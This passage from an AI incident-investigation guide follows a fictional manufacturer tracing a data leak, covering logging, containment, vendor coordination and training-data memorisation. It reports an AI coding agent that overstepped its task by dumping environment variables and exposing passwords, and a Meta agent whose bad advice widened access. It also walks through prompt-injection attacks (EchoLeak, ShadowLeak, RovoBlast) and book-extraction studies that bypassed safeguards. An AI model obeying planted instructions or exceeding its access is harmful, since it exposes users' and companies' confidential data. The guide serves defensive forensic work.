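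Neither method helps if the conditions have changed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that cloud providers may replace a model without changing its name. Someone may have edited the specification, or the assistant's memory may contain new notes. In an abstract in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that investigations of AI agents fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. For Halvern's assistant, this would mean saving the complete input, model version, temperature and random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices) with every answer.

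Replays are still worth trying, because a replay that reproduces the leak gives investigators something to experiment on. Failed replays are weak evidence. If the leak appears in a fraction p of attempts, the chance of missing it in n independent attempts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a leak appears in 2% of attempts, there is a 36% chance that 50 attempts would all miss it. Halvern would need 149 clean attempts to get that chance below 5%, and only if the conditions matched the original ones. The raw output in the log is the only dependable evidence of what the contractor saw.

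The classifier's output is easier to reproduce. If Halvern has saved the model file and the photograph, running the model on that photograph again should nearly always give the same label, except perhaps for parts near the borderline between sound and defective.

### Logs that contain controlled data

Complete logs create a second problem because if the assistant leaks a paragraph from a controlled specification, the log will contain that paragraph too. A screenshot in the help-desk ticket and an email sent to ask a colleague whether the text looks familiar will also contain it. An investigator needs the same authorization to read these copies as to read the specification.

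AWS recommends limiting access to such logs to as few people as possible and masking sensitive data in them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing redacted prompts, or a hash with details such as the time, user and model, when the full text is too sensitive. However, redaction may delete the sentence that investigators need to trace. A hash lets them check whether a prompt exactly matches a text they already have, but they can't recover an unknown prompt from it, and even one extra space prevents a match.

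Halvern should therefore keep two logs. Most analysts use only the working log, which holds times, session numbers, document identifiers and redacted text. The full log is encrypted and has the same access rules as the most sensitive data in it, and the system records every time someone opens it. Ezell and colleagues make a similar distinction between redacted logs in incident reports and complete logs available to investigators.

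Halvern also has to decide how long to keep the logs. Longer retention gives investigators more evidence, but it costs more, gives a thief more to steal and may conflict with privacy law or a customer contract. CoSAI advises setting retention goals when designing the system. Saul recommends checking that retention covers the average time it takes to detect an incident, starting with the most important systems, but the average can be too short. If a company took 5, 10, 15, 20 and 150 days to notice five incidents, the average would be 40 days, and logs kept for 40 days would no longer cover the start of the incident that took 150 days to notice.

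Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that the company extends when an incident needs further investigation. Halvern could keep full prompts and outputs for 180 days, and version logs and provenance records for as long as any model that depends on them is in use. Opening a case should automatically suspend deletion of the relevant logs.

### The first hours

Once a trigger fires, the usual order is:

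1. Open a case, note the time and copy the evidence.
2. Freeze retraining, data ingestion, automatic updates and scheduled deletion.
3. Contain the harm with the least drastic step that stops it.
4. Record every change that responders make.

CoSAI calls for making forensic copies before containing an incident, while the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives priority to stopping ongoing harm. If the assistant is still showing controlled data to outsiders, Halvern can't wait for someone to copy a large retrieval store. It can usually block those users at the login page within seconds, without disturbing the evidence inside the system, and then start copying.

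For a leak, responders should save the whole session, the assistant's memory, the retrieval store with its permissions, the system prompt and the filter settings. They should save temporary data first, because a restart may erase it. For a performance drop, they should save the current and previous models, the training photographs and labels, the history of label changes, the training logs and the camera settings. They should also set aside the misjudged brackets, because an inspector can't recheck a scrapped part.

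Each copy needs a hash and a chain of custody, which is a record of who made the copy, when, and who has handled it since. OWASP recommends storing the copies where nobody can alter them. Responders should be careful about using another AI tool to summarise the evidence, since CoSAI warns that attackers can target such tools too. A planted document that misled Halvern's assistant might also mislead the tool that analyses it, so the tool should run in an isolated environment.

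Freezing prevents the next automatic job from changing the system under investigation. Halvern's inspectors can keep photographing parts, but the new photographs should go into a holding folder instead of the training set. The retrieval store should also stop importing documents.

Responders should record a fault before fixing it, even when the fault is obvious. An engineer who finds a controlled specification in an open folder will want to restrict access immediately, but should first save the permission list and access history, because some systems show only current permissions. This takes a minute or two. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, counts responses to earlier incidents among the points where things can go wrong in an AI system. A record of responders' own changes lets investigators distinguish the effects of those changes from the original fault.

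### Choosing the least drastic containment

| Step | When it fits | Main weakness | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a session or account | One person received the leak | Other users may get the same text | Conversation and memory, if the software clears them on closing |
| Filter outputs | The leaked text is easy to recognise | Paraphrases get through | Raw output, if the log keeps only filtered text |
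| Switch off retrieval | The text came from a retrieved document | Memorised text can still appear | The search index and permissions, if staff delete or rebuild them |
| Roll back the model | A drop followed an update or retraining | The older version may have the same fault, or not suit current parts | The suspect model, if the old one overwrites it |
| Take the system offline | No smaller step stops serious harm | Useful work stops | Temporary files and working memory, if the machine shuts down |

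After the leak to the contractor, Halvern could suspend the contractor's session and then check the retrieval log. If the leaked paragraph came from one collection of documents, switching off that collection for outside users stops the known route, and engineers can keep using the rest. If the paragraph isn't in the logged input, switching off retrieval may not stop the leak, so Halvern should block all outside users until it knows more.

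CoSAI's containment steps for assistants with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. These steps can stop a planted instruction from affecting later conversations, but they also delete the instruction. Responders should copy the memory and history before clearing them.

For the performance drop, the best first step is for inspectors to check every bracket by hand while the classifier keeps running without the power to approve parts. This step isn't in the table because it changes the factory's procedure rather than the model. It keeps new cracked brackets from getting through, and each hand-checked part shows whether the classifier is still making the same mistakes. Halvern also holds any shipments that the classifier has already approved. Rolling back the model can wait until investigators know more about the cause.

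Saul describes customers whose improvised containment did more damage than the attacker. Some broke other services by rolling back a model, and others stopped production by isolating a document store. OWASP advises checking which business processes depend on a model's outputs before taking the model offline.

### A containment plan before deployment

Brennen of In-Q-Tel recommends writing a short-term containment plan before deployment, which lets Halvern make these choices in advance. Brennen's topics for a wider incident policy include who makes decisions, how staff reproduce and verify an incident, chain of custody, and when to watch an attacker instead of intervening. Watching may reveal more about the attacker, but Halvern shouldn't let a leak of controlled data continue for that purpose.

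Saul's version is a decision tree for each component. It lists the containment options, their consequences for the business and who may accept those consequences. Halvern's tree might be short. If the assistant leaks data, the security analyst on duty may block outside users without asking anyone, and engineers use an ordinary document search instead. If missed defects exceed the limit, the shift manager may order inspection by hand, but only the incident commander may stop the line.

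Before deployment, Halvern also has to check that the fallback is possible. If the factory makes 600 brackets a day and each takes five minutes to inspect, inspecting them all takes 50 hours of work a day, or about seven inspectors. A company with only three inspectors would have to slow production.

The plan should also require the incident commander to review the containment at least weekly and record the reason for keeping, tightening or relaxing it. Microsoft warns that investigators may narrow down the contributing factors in an AI incident without isolating a single defect, so a plan that keeps the classifier out of use "until we find the cause" could keep it out indefinitely.

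### When a vendor hosts the model

If a vendor runs the assistant's model, the work and the evidence are split between two companies. CoSAI makes the provider responsible for the underlying model and the servers that run it, and the customer for prompts, application filters, compliance monitoring and incident detection. Halvern might therefore be the first to notice a problem whose explanation is on the vendor's servers. A practical division of duties would be:

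| Task | Halvern | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep evidence | Logs everything that it sends and receives | Preserves server logs, model versions and change records |
| Detect | Monitors outputs and test scores | Monitors its servers and its employees' access |
| Contain | Blocks users, replaces access keys, stops requests | Restores an earlier model, isolates affected servers |
| Follow up | Rechecks outputs from the affected period | Explains the cause and the repair |

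Halvern shouldn't rely on the vendor's copy of its conversations. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default. Such an agreement is attractive to a company with controlled data because it leaves fewer copies to leak, but it also means Halvern's own log may be the only one.

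In the first hours, Halvern should send the vendor the request numbers, times and model version, and ask it in writing to suspend deletion and preserve its records. OWASP advises customers to replace the access keys for a compromised model, limit or suspend requests to it, and demand a root-cause analysis. Engineers should save the connection's code and settings before disabling it, because the fault may be in Halvern's own software.

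The cause of a vulnerability may remain partly unknown even after the vulnerability is published. In the EchoLeak case, researchers showed that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices still don't contain enough information to determine why the model followed those instructions. Investigators would need the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning traces and the change logs, which aren't public.

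*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that outside users can detect a provider's switch to a cheaper or less precise version of a model by comparing outputs, so Halvern can test for this without the vendor's help. If Halvern runs its fixed questions several times a day, a lasting change in the answers is a reason to ask the vendor about an update. A single different answer is not enough reason to ask, because batching can cause one.

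Before deployment, the contract should also specify how long the vendor keeps logs, how quickly it must report a breach, whether it announces model changes, and whom Halvern can call at night. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access to the same model version and runtime environment. Halvern is unlikely to receive the weights, but it could negotiate for the vendor to keep the old version and run the investigators' tests on it.

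## Tracing where leaked data came from

After containing a suspected leak and saving the evidence, Halvern's investigators check whether the text is genuine, whether the person who saw it was entitled to it, and how it got into the output. They do the easiest checks first because these may end the case. For example, if the assistant invented the text, they don't need to look for a folder that was left open.

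### Checking whether the text is genuine

A language model can easily generate fake text that looks controlled, because it produces likely next tokens. Halvern's assistant was fine-tuned on thousands of part numbers, so it has learned the pattern "HA-" followed by four digits and can produce numbers that don't belong to any part. Markings are even easier to fake. Government agencies publish their marking rules, so a foundation model's training data probably included the standard markings many times, and the model may put one at the top of a made-up test procedure.

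A genuine paragraph may also appear without its marking, because retrieval software usually splits documents into short passages, and the passage the model received may not include the page header that held the marking. A marking is a good reason to open a case but weak evidence that the text is real.

A matching part number is weak evidence too. Four digits allow 10,000 numbers, so if Halvern has assigned 3,000 of them, a number chosen at random has a 30% chance of belonging to a real part. Suppose that the output also gives that part's correct tolerance, out of 20 plausible values, and its correct torque, out of 50. The chance of getting all three right at random is:

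0.3 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 0.0003

That is 3 in 10,000. The true chance is higher, because models produce common values more often and many brackets share them. Unusual details are better evidence, such as a typo copied from the original or a sequence of steps that isn't in any public standard.

For copied text, a program can measure the overlap. It converts both texts to the same form (lower case, no line breaks) and cuts the fragment into every possible run of, say, eight consecutive words. It then calculates:

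overlap = runs that also occur in the document ÷ all runs in the fragment

A 30-word fragment has 23 eight-word runs. If the assistant changed one word in the middle, eight of them no longer match, which leaves an overlap of 15/23, or about 65%. An exact search for the whole fragment would find nothing.

A paraphrase may not repeat any eight consecutive words from its source. Software that searches by meaning can find the closest passages, but an engineer then has to compare the facts. For example, "hold at 190 °C for three hours" and "bake for 180 minutes at 374 °F" are the same instruction in different units.

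Investigators should also check public standards and old versions of Halvern's documents. A stock sentence about cleaning a surface may appear in fifty manuals, so finding it in a controlled specification proves little. If the fragment contains a torque value that Halvern replaced in April and the retrieval store has held only the new version since then, the text probably came from somewhere else. Investigators should make these comparisons inside the company, because pasting the fragment into a public search engine or chatbot would disclose it again.

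Some outputs mix real and invented details, and one that attaches a real test temperature to an invented part number still discloses the temperature. If the search finds nothing, investigators should write "no match found" and list where they looked, since the foundation model may have been trained on a customer's document that Halvern never held. An invented procedure isn't a leak, but engineers should still correct it before somebody follows it.

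### Checking whether the recipient was entitled to it

Law, contract or policy determines what a person is entitled to see, and software permissions are only an attempt to enforce those rules. Investigators should find out what the recipient was entitled to see when the output appeared, and separately what the software allowed. If a contractor's account could open a folder that the contract put off limits, that mismatch is a likely cause of the leak.

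In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's email and documents, summarised some items labelled confidential despite a setting meant to exclude them. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, in which the company blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot use labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers had first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Fox News' *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* reports that the company did not disclose how many organisations were affected.

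Under Halvern's definition, this wouldn't be an output leak, because the messages were the user's own. It would still count as an incident if the definition covered breaches of security policy, because the company had told the assistant not to process those messages. Halvern's case form should therefore record whether the reader was entitled to see the text and whether the assistant was allowed to use it.

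The user may not be the only recipient of the output. A colleague may have opened a shared conversation, or the answer may have contained a link that sent data to an outside server. Investigators need to list everywhere the output went before they conclude that nobody unauthorised received it.

### Searching the logged input first

The quickest way to find how leaked data reached the output is to search the complete logged input, including the user's messages, retrieved passages, memory notes and tool results, for the leaked fragment. A match usually identifies the source within minutes.

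If there is no match, investigators compare the raw output in the log with what the recipient saw. Suppose the contractor's screenshot shows a paragraph that isn't in the raw output. The model didn't produce it for that contractor, so the fault is probably in the software that delivers answers. If the raw output contains the paragraph, the model is the likely source.

The table lists the checks in order of increasing effort. The times are rough estimates for a company that already keeps the necessary logs.

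| Route | What confirms it | What excludes it | Repeat test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own input | The fragment is in an earlier message or uploaded file | The complete session log doesn't contain it | None needed | Minutes |
| Retrieved document with wrong permissions | The fragment is in a retrieved passage that this user had no right to see | No retrieved passage contains it | Ask again from a test account, before and after correcting the permissions | An hour |
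| Shared memory or cache | The fragment belongs to another user's note, session or cached answer | All memory and cache entries belong to this user, and the raw output matches what the user saw | Put a canary in one test account and look for it from another | Hours |
| Tool call | A tool result contains the fragment | No tool ran, or none returned it | Call the tool directly with the same parameters and access rights | Hours |
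| Hidden instructions | The input contains instructions that the assistant followed, and removing them stops the leak | Reviewers find none in the complete input | Run an isolated copy with and without the suspect document | A day |
| Model's weights | The fragment recurs when the model runs alone | Very hard to exclude | Question the model with retrieval, memory and tools switched off | Days |

Hidden instructions can work together with any other route by which data leaks. For example, investigators may be able to tell from the retrieval log exactly which specification the text came from, but the assistant may have looked for it because of instructions hidden in an attacker's email. Investigators should therefore read the rest of the input even if they find the passage quickly.

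### Text that the user supplied

If the contractor pasted in the paragraph and the assistant repeated it, the contractor learned nothing new from the assistant. Halvern still has to find out how the contractor got the paragraph.

However, the person named in a log may not have written the message. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* describes a flaw that the security company Varonis made public in August 2026. A link could place an attacker's instructions in the chat of anyone who clicked it. The assistant could then collect company data and use its browsing tool to post the data outside the company. Nothing showed that the session had started from an outside link, and the audit trail resembled ordinary research. Atlassian has fixed the flaw. Investigators should ask the user whether they typed the prompt and check the web address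 that opened the session.

### Memory and shared caches

A cache is a temporary store that saves software from querying a database for every request. A faulty cache can send a user's data to a stranger even if every permission is correct and the model works properly.

This happened to OpenAI in March 2023, and OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how. The company's servers reused a pool of connections to the cache. A server sent a request over a connection and then read the next answer that came back. If the request was cancelled between those two steps, the answer stayed in the connection, and a later request from a different user could receive it. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but the software accepted the leftover data if it was of the expected type. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused far more cancellations.

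A bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and possibly the first message of a new one. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, although OpenAI believed the number whose data someone else actually saw was extremely low. OpenAI took the service offline, patched the bug and combined several data sources to work out whom to notify.

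A fault like this tends to begin just after a software change and to give unrelated users unrelated data. Replaying one user's question probably won't reproduce the fault, because it depends on the timing of other people's requests. The version log and reports from other users are more useful.

Data can also cross between organisations. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, found a bug in the server that connected its customers' data to AI tools. UpGuard (2025) quotes Asana's disclosure that the bug could have exposed information to other users of that server, and reports that no outside attack caused it. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* puts the exposure at about a month and adds that each user's access scope limited it. Asana disabled the feature from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection, according to SANS's *NewsBites*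 (2025). Such a call might have looked normal in a customer's tool log, because it succeeded and came from a legitimate user. Halvern should therefore log which organisation owns each item a tool returns.

Separate accounts may still share supporting services. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* (September 2026) reports that Check Point researchers found an internal service where ChatGPT's agents could read notes left by agents in other accounts. In their demonstration, planted instructions made one user's agent collect email data and leave it there for another account. OpenAI closed that path. When Halvern tests isolation with canaries, it should place one everywhere a test account can write, not only in the chat history.

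### Tool calls

For tools, the main question in the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* is what the model can read, disclose, modify or trigger, "and with whose privileges". Suppose that Halvern's assistant queries the parts database through one service account that can read everything. Every request then reaches the database as authorised, whoever asked the question. To find the cause of a leak to a contractor, investigators can call the tool directly with the contractor's own rights. If the call fails, the service account gave the assistant access that the contractor lacked. If it succeeds, the database's own permissions are wrong.

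When an AI assistant calls a tool, the called system's logs may not identify the user. AWS notes that these logs record the AI application as the caller, so investigators have to match the time and session number against the assistant's own log.

A tool can also return far more than the task requires. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review and collected all of the computer's variables instead, exposing live passwords. It also read entire configuration files across ten sessions. The assistant produced an account admitting what it had done, but investigators shouldn't accept such an account without the tool log, because a model can invent a description of its own actions just as it can invent other output.

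Sometimes an assistant contributes to a disclosure without revealing controlled data itself. In March 2026 an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect technical advice on an internal forum, and an employee followed it. For almost two hours, engineers had access to company and user data they weren't authorized to see, according to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had mishandled user data. Searching the agent's output for controlled text would have found nothing, so investigators of a similar case should look at recent permission changes.

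### Instructions hidden in a document

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-documented example of a leak caused by prompt injection. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack worked. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions that look like ordinary business text. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, the software retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer. The program that displays the answer loads the address automatically, which sends the details to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

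The security company Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, stating that it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

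An investigator who looked only at the employee's screen could have missed the leak, because the employee was entitled to see everything in the answer. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer's cited sources would have been incomplete. An investigator needed to check the retrieval log and the record of outgoing web requests.

However, the company's own records may not include the outgoing request. In a related flaw called ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send inbox data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the service's side, so the user's browser and the company's devices might have no trace of it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. If a vendor hosts the assistant, Halvern has to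 ask the vendor for records of outgoing requests before they expire.

To test for hidden instructions, investigators first list every item in the input that an outsider could have written or edited. They read the raw text, because a page can contain words too small or pale for a reader to notice. Searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" isn't enough, because the EchoLeak email contained no such phrases. They then run an isolated copy of the assistant with no internet connection and with canaries in place of the controlled data. If a canary leaks in 12 of 20 runs with the suspect email and in none of 20 without it, the email very probably caused the leak. The test doesn't show that the sender meant harm, as a clumsy but honest request to "include all project details" might have the same effect.

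### The model's weights

If the leaked fragment is genuine and appears in the model's raw output but not in its complete input, the leading explanation is that it came from the model's weights. Engineers then test the model alone, without retrieval, memory or tools. If it outputs the passage again, it can reproduce the passage from its weights. If it doesn't, the engineers may not have found the right prompt.

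Investigators should check that the retrieval log is complete before concluding that the leaked data came from the model's weights. Otherwise, Halvern could spend weeks retraining a model while the actual source, an open folder, remained accessible.

### When the text turns up outside the company

If somebody finds a Halvern specification on a public website, there may be no suspicious session to examine, but canaries help if Halvern planted them in advance. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* explains that each fake password or key in the Dragos experiment existed in only one prompt, so any use of it identified the prompt that someone had read. Some of the stolen prompts were sent with a setting that should have prevented storage. OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many AI providers, removed three of them. Cybernews adds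 that some links were opened months after the only request that contained them, and that one link appeared in a company's internal chat in China.

Halvern could apply the same idea to its own routes by putting one canary in the retrieval copy of a specification, a different one in the fine-tuning copy and a new one in each test prompt it sends to the vendor. Whichever canary surfaced would narrow down the source of the leak. It wouldn't identify the thief, and the delays in the Dragos experiment mean the theft may have happened months before the canary surfaced.

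### A worked example

A contractor who maintains Halvern's test rigs asks the assistant how long brackets stay in the furnace after plating. The answer includes a 42-word sentence that looks like part of a specification, and the contractor reports it at 9:10 on Tuesday. The security analyst on duty blocks outside users and copies the session.

An engineer with access to CUI compares the sentence with Halvern's records. The sentence has 35 overlapping runs of eight words, and 27 of them (77%) occur in the current version of a controlled specification. The other eight don't match because the assistant changed "furnace" to "oven" in the middle of the sentence. The sentence gives a heating time of 3 hours and 40 minutes, which the engineer can't find in any public standard. The fragment is therefore genuine. The contractor's agreement covers only commercial parts, and the specification belongs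 to a defence contract, so this is an output leak with a severity of 3.

The analyst searches the logged input and finds the sentence in the second of five retrieved passages. The contractor's messages don't contain it, the assistant had no memory notes for this user, no tool ran, and the raw output matches the contractor's screenshot. By 10:00 Halvern has confirmed that the text came from the retrieval store.

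The retrieval log also shows that the software checked the contractor's access and allowed it. Either the document system gave contractors access, or the search index was using out-of-date permissions. The document system's history shows that it did give them access. Eight days earlier, an engineer had moved 14 specifications into the shared folder for test-rig manuals, and the files took on that folder's permissions. The index copied the new permissions the same night.

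Investigators still check for an attack. The engineer confirms moving the files to help a colleague, and the login came from the engineer's usual computer. The five retrieved passages contain no hidden instructions, and investigators find no unexpected outgoing requests in Halvern's or the vendor's records. These findings are good evidence of a mistake, though they can't completely rule out a deliberate act by the engineer.

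Next, they test an isolated copy of the assistant from an account with the contractor's rights. With the faulty permissions, the sentence appears in 18 of 20 answers. After they restore the permissions and rebuild the index, it appears in none of 20, and the log shows the software blocking the document every time. This confirms that the permissions error caused the leak.

The analyst then searches the retrieval log by document instead of by user. Over the eight days, the assistant used passages from three of the 14 specifications in nine answers to four contractors, only one of whom had reported anything.

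Engineers still have to question the model on its own, because Halvern fine-tuned the assistant on the same specification and its weights may also contain the sentence. Twenty clean answers can't rule this out, since a differently worded question might produce the sentence more often. Outside users stay blocked until this test is done.

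## When a model repeats its training data

The folder permissions explain Tuesday's leak to the contractor, but Halvern's engineers still have to find out whether the assistant can produce the same sentence from its weights alone. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model's weights, from extraction, in which the model reproduces memorised text in its output. People often confuse the two, but a model may have memorised text that nobody has managed to extract.

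### Why models memorise

Training lowers a language model's loss by raising the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. General patterns are enough to predict most tokens. For example, a model can learn from thousands of manuals that "place the part in the" is often followed by "furnace" or "oven". But no general pattern predicts that Halvern's heating time is 3 hours and 40 minutes, so training can lower the loss on that number only by storing something specific to the passage. Researchers don't fully understand why models memorize some passages and not others (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*).

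Repetition usually makes memorisation more likely. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, with between 1 and 50 copies of each. They gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the output contained the right one. After ordinary training, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B produced at least half of the items that had 10 copies. Gemma-3-1B reached that level only at 50 copies. VaultGemma-1B, whose developers pre-trained it with a method that limits each example's influence, never reached it. Training went over the data three times, so each model was trained on a ten-copy item 30 times.

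Halvern can't use this experiment to set a safe number of copies, because two models of about the same size differed fivefold. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that frequency predicted leakage poorly. The results may differ because Noor and colleagues set the number of copies themselves, whereas in ordinary data frequent items also differ from rare ones in other ways. Halvern should also count passages instead of files, because the fine-tuning set may contain a specification only once while five older revisions and a dozen test reports repeat its furnace instructions.

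Larger models generally memorise more. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, tested the Pythia models on 10,000 examples from the Enron emails in their training data. The share they could extract in one attempt rose from 0.76% for the model with 1 billion weights to 3.07% for the one with 12 billion. But larger models don't memorise more of every text. Cooper and colleagues found that Pythia 12B had at least an even chance of reproducing passages covering 0.26% of the novel *Sandman Slim*, against 0.12% for Llama 3.1 70B, which is almost six times as large.

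A model has fewer chances to memorise a text that has few copies in its training data, but unusual wording seems to make a text easier to recognise as part of that data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found this effect for texts with unusual words and for long texts. A specification full of part numbers would probably be easier to recognise too.

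Fine-tuning on a small data set adds to the risk because developers often train on the set several times and each document makes up a larger share of it. *Hubble* (2025), which trained models on data with deliberately planted text, compared training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens and found that memorisation was weaker with the larger set. Fine-tuning also comes at the end of training, and the 2025 study of membership inference found that texts from late in training were easier to detect than earlier ones.

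### Extraction and its probability

Verbatim extraction means getting a model to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word. In the usual test, researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with the other 50. They often make one attempt, with the software picking the most probable token at every step.

A single attempt of this kind can miss a passage that ordinary users could see. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues give an example in which the correct token was only the second most probable at one point, so the test chose a wrong token and the output never returned to the passage. With the random sampling that most chat software uses, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage.

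Their alternative is to measure that chance. If one query yields a passage with probability p, then n independent queries with the same prompt and settings yield it at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 90% takes 2,302 queries.

A leak that one person saw once may therefore come from a passage the model can produce again at any time. At p = 0.001, if Halvern's staff ask similar questions 1,000 times a month, somebody will probably see the passage within a month or two. One sighting gives only a rough estimate of p. If the logs contain 1,000 comparable queries and one leak, the best estimate is 1 in 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180.

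Engineers don't have to send thousands of queries if they can see the probability that the model gives to each token. They feed the known passage through the model once and multiply:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if every token has a 90% probability, the whole passage has only a 0.5% probability of appearing, so a passage with a probability above 0.1% is remarkable. Cooper and colleagues ran the calculation on a novel published after Llama 3.1's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion.

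A low p for the exact wording can be misleading, because the model may still be likely to produce a near copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) includes a passage for which the method found no chance of an exact copy but an 86% chance of a copy within five small edits. For Halvern, an output that changes "furnace" to "oven" discloses just as much as the original. A low result from this test is also weaker evidence for a chatbot than for a model that simply completes text, because chatbots are trained to answer a message instead of continuing it.

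### What recent studies have extracted

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders could extract training text from a language model, and Nasr and colleagues did the same with ChatGPT in 2023. The longest passage they extracted from ChatGPT was slightly over 4,000 characters. Since then, researchers have extracted whole books.

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, calculated p for each 50-token passage and counted it as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. Most of the models had memorised little of most books. But the passages that Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance each of producing covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those it had at least a 50% chance each of producing covered 43%. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of random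 passages from the whole collection of nearly 200,000 books. A model can have a low average and still have memorised one document in full, so Halvern should test the leaked specification itself and not a random sample of its fine-tuning set.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against repeating training data, but these don't always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover 13 books from four commercial models. They gave the models a short opening from each book and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8% of one *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. These figures come from the most successful runs, with different settings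 for each model, so they don't rank the models by risk. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% or less, and the procedure failed, as expected, on a novel published after the models' training.

These books are poor substitutes for a controlled specification because the internet is full of copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*, while Halvern's document may exist in a few dozen copies, all inside the company and its customer. The experiment by Noor and colleagues is closer to Halvern's case because it used fine-tuning and private details, although its models had only one or two billion weights.

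Long matches are much stronger evidence of memorisation than short ones. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports tests of fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books left out of the fine-tuning data. Its main result is that a model could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who co-wrote both book studies above, argues that the measurement is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 outputs per excerpt, and each prompt contained a detailed summary of the passage. A capable model could match five words by chance or by rearranging the summary. The study also lacks a test on books that the models could not have memorised. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction.

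Cooper argues that a match should be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, to count as evidence of memorisation. Halvern's earlier eight-word matches can help identify which document a fragment came from, but they can't show that the fragment came from the model's weights. A longer match can't show this either if the text was already in the prompt. The contractor's 42-word sentence was in a retrieved passage, so its appearance in the answer isn't evidence of memorisation.

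### Four tests for an investigator

| Test | What it needs | How it can wrongly suggest memorisation | How it can miss memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | The fine-tuning set, and the vendor's help with the rest | The text is in the set, but the output came from elsewhere | Reworded copies, or pre-training data that nobody can search |
| Compare true and false details | Token probabilities and a list of plausible alternatives | The true detail is common in the industry | The prompt doesn't bring out the detail |
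| Measure a canary's exposure | Random strings planted before training | By chance, at a rate that investigators can calculate | The model memorised other text but not the canary |
| Membership inference | The model's loss on the text, and ideally many comparison models | The model trained on similar text | The text left only a weak trace |

The easiest test is to search the fine-tuning set for the passage. If it isn't there in any form, the model can't have learned it from fine-tuning, though it might have learned it in pre-training. If it is there, investigators should look for other sources before concluding that the model learned it from that copy. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, which its developers had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short passages from one. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech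 by Barack Obama, which the model had probably learned from other documents.

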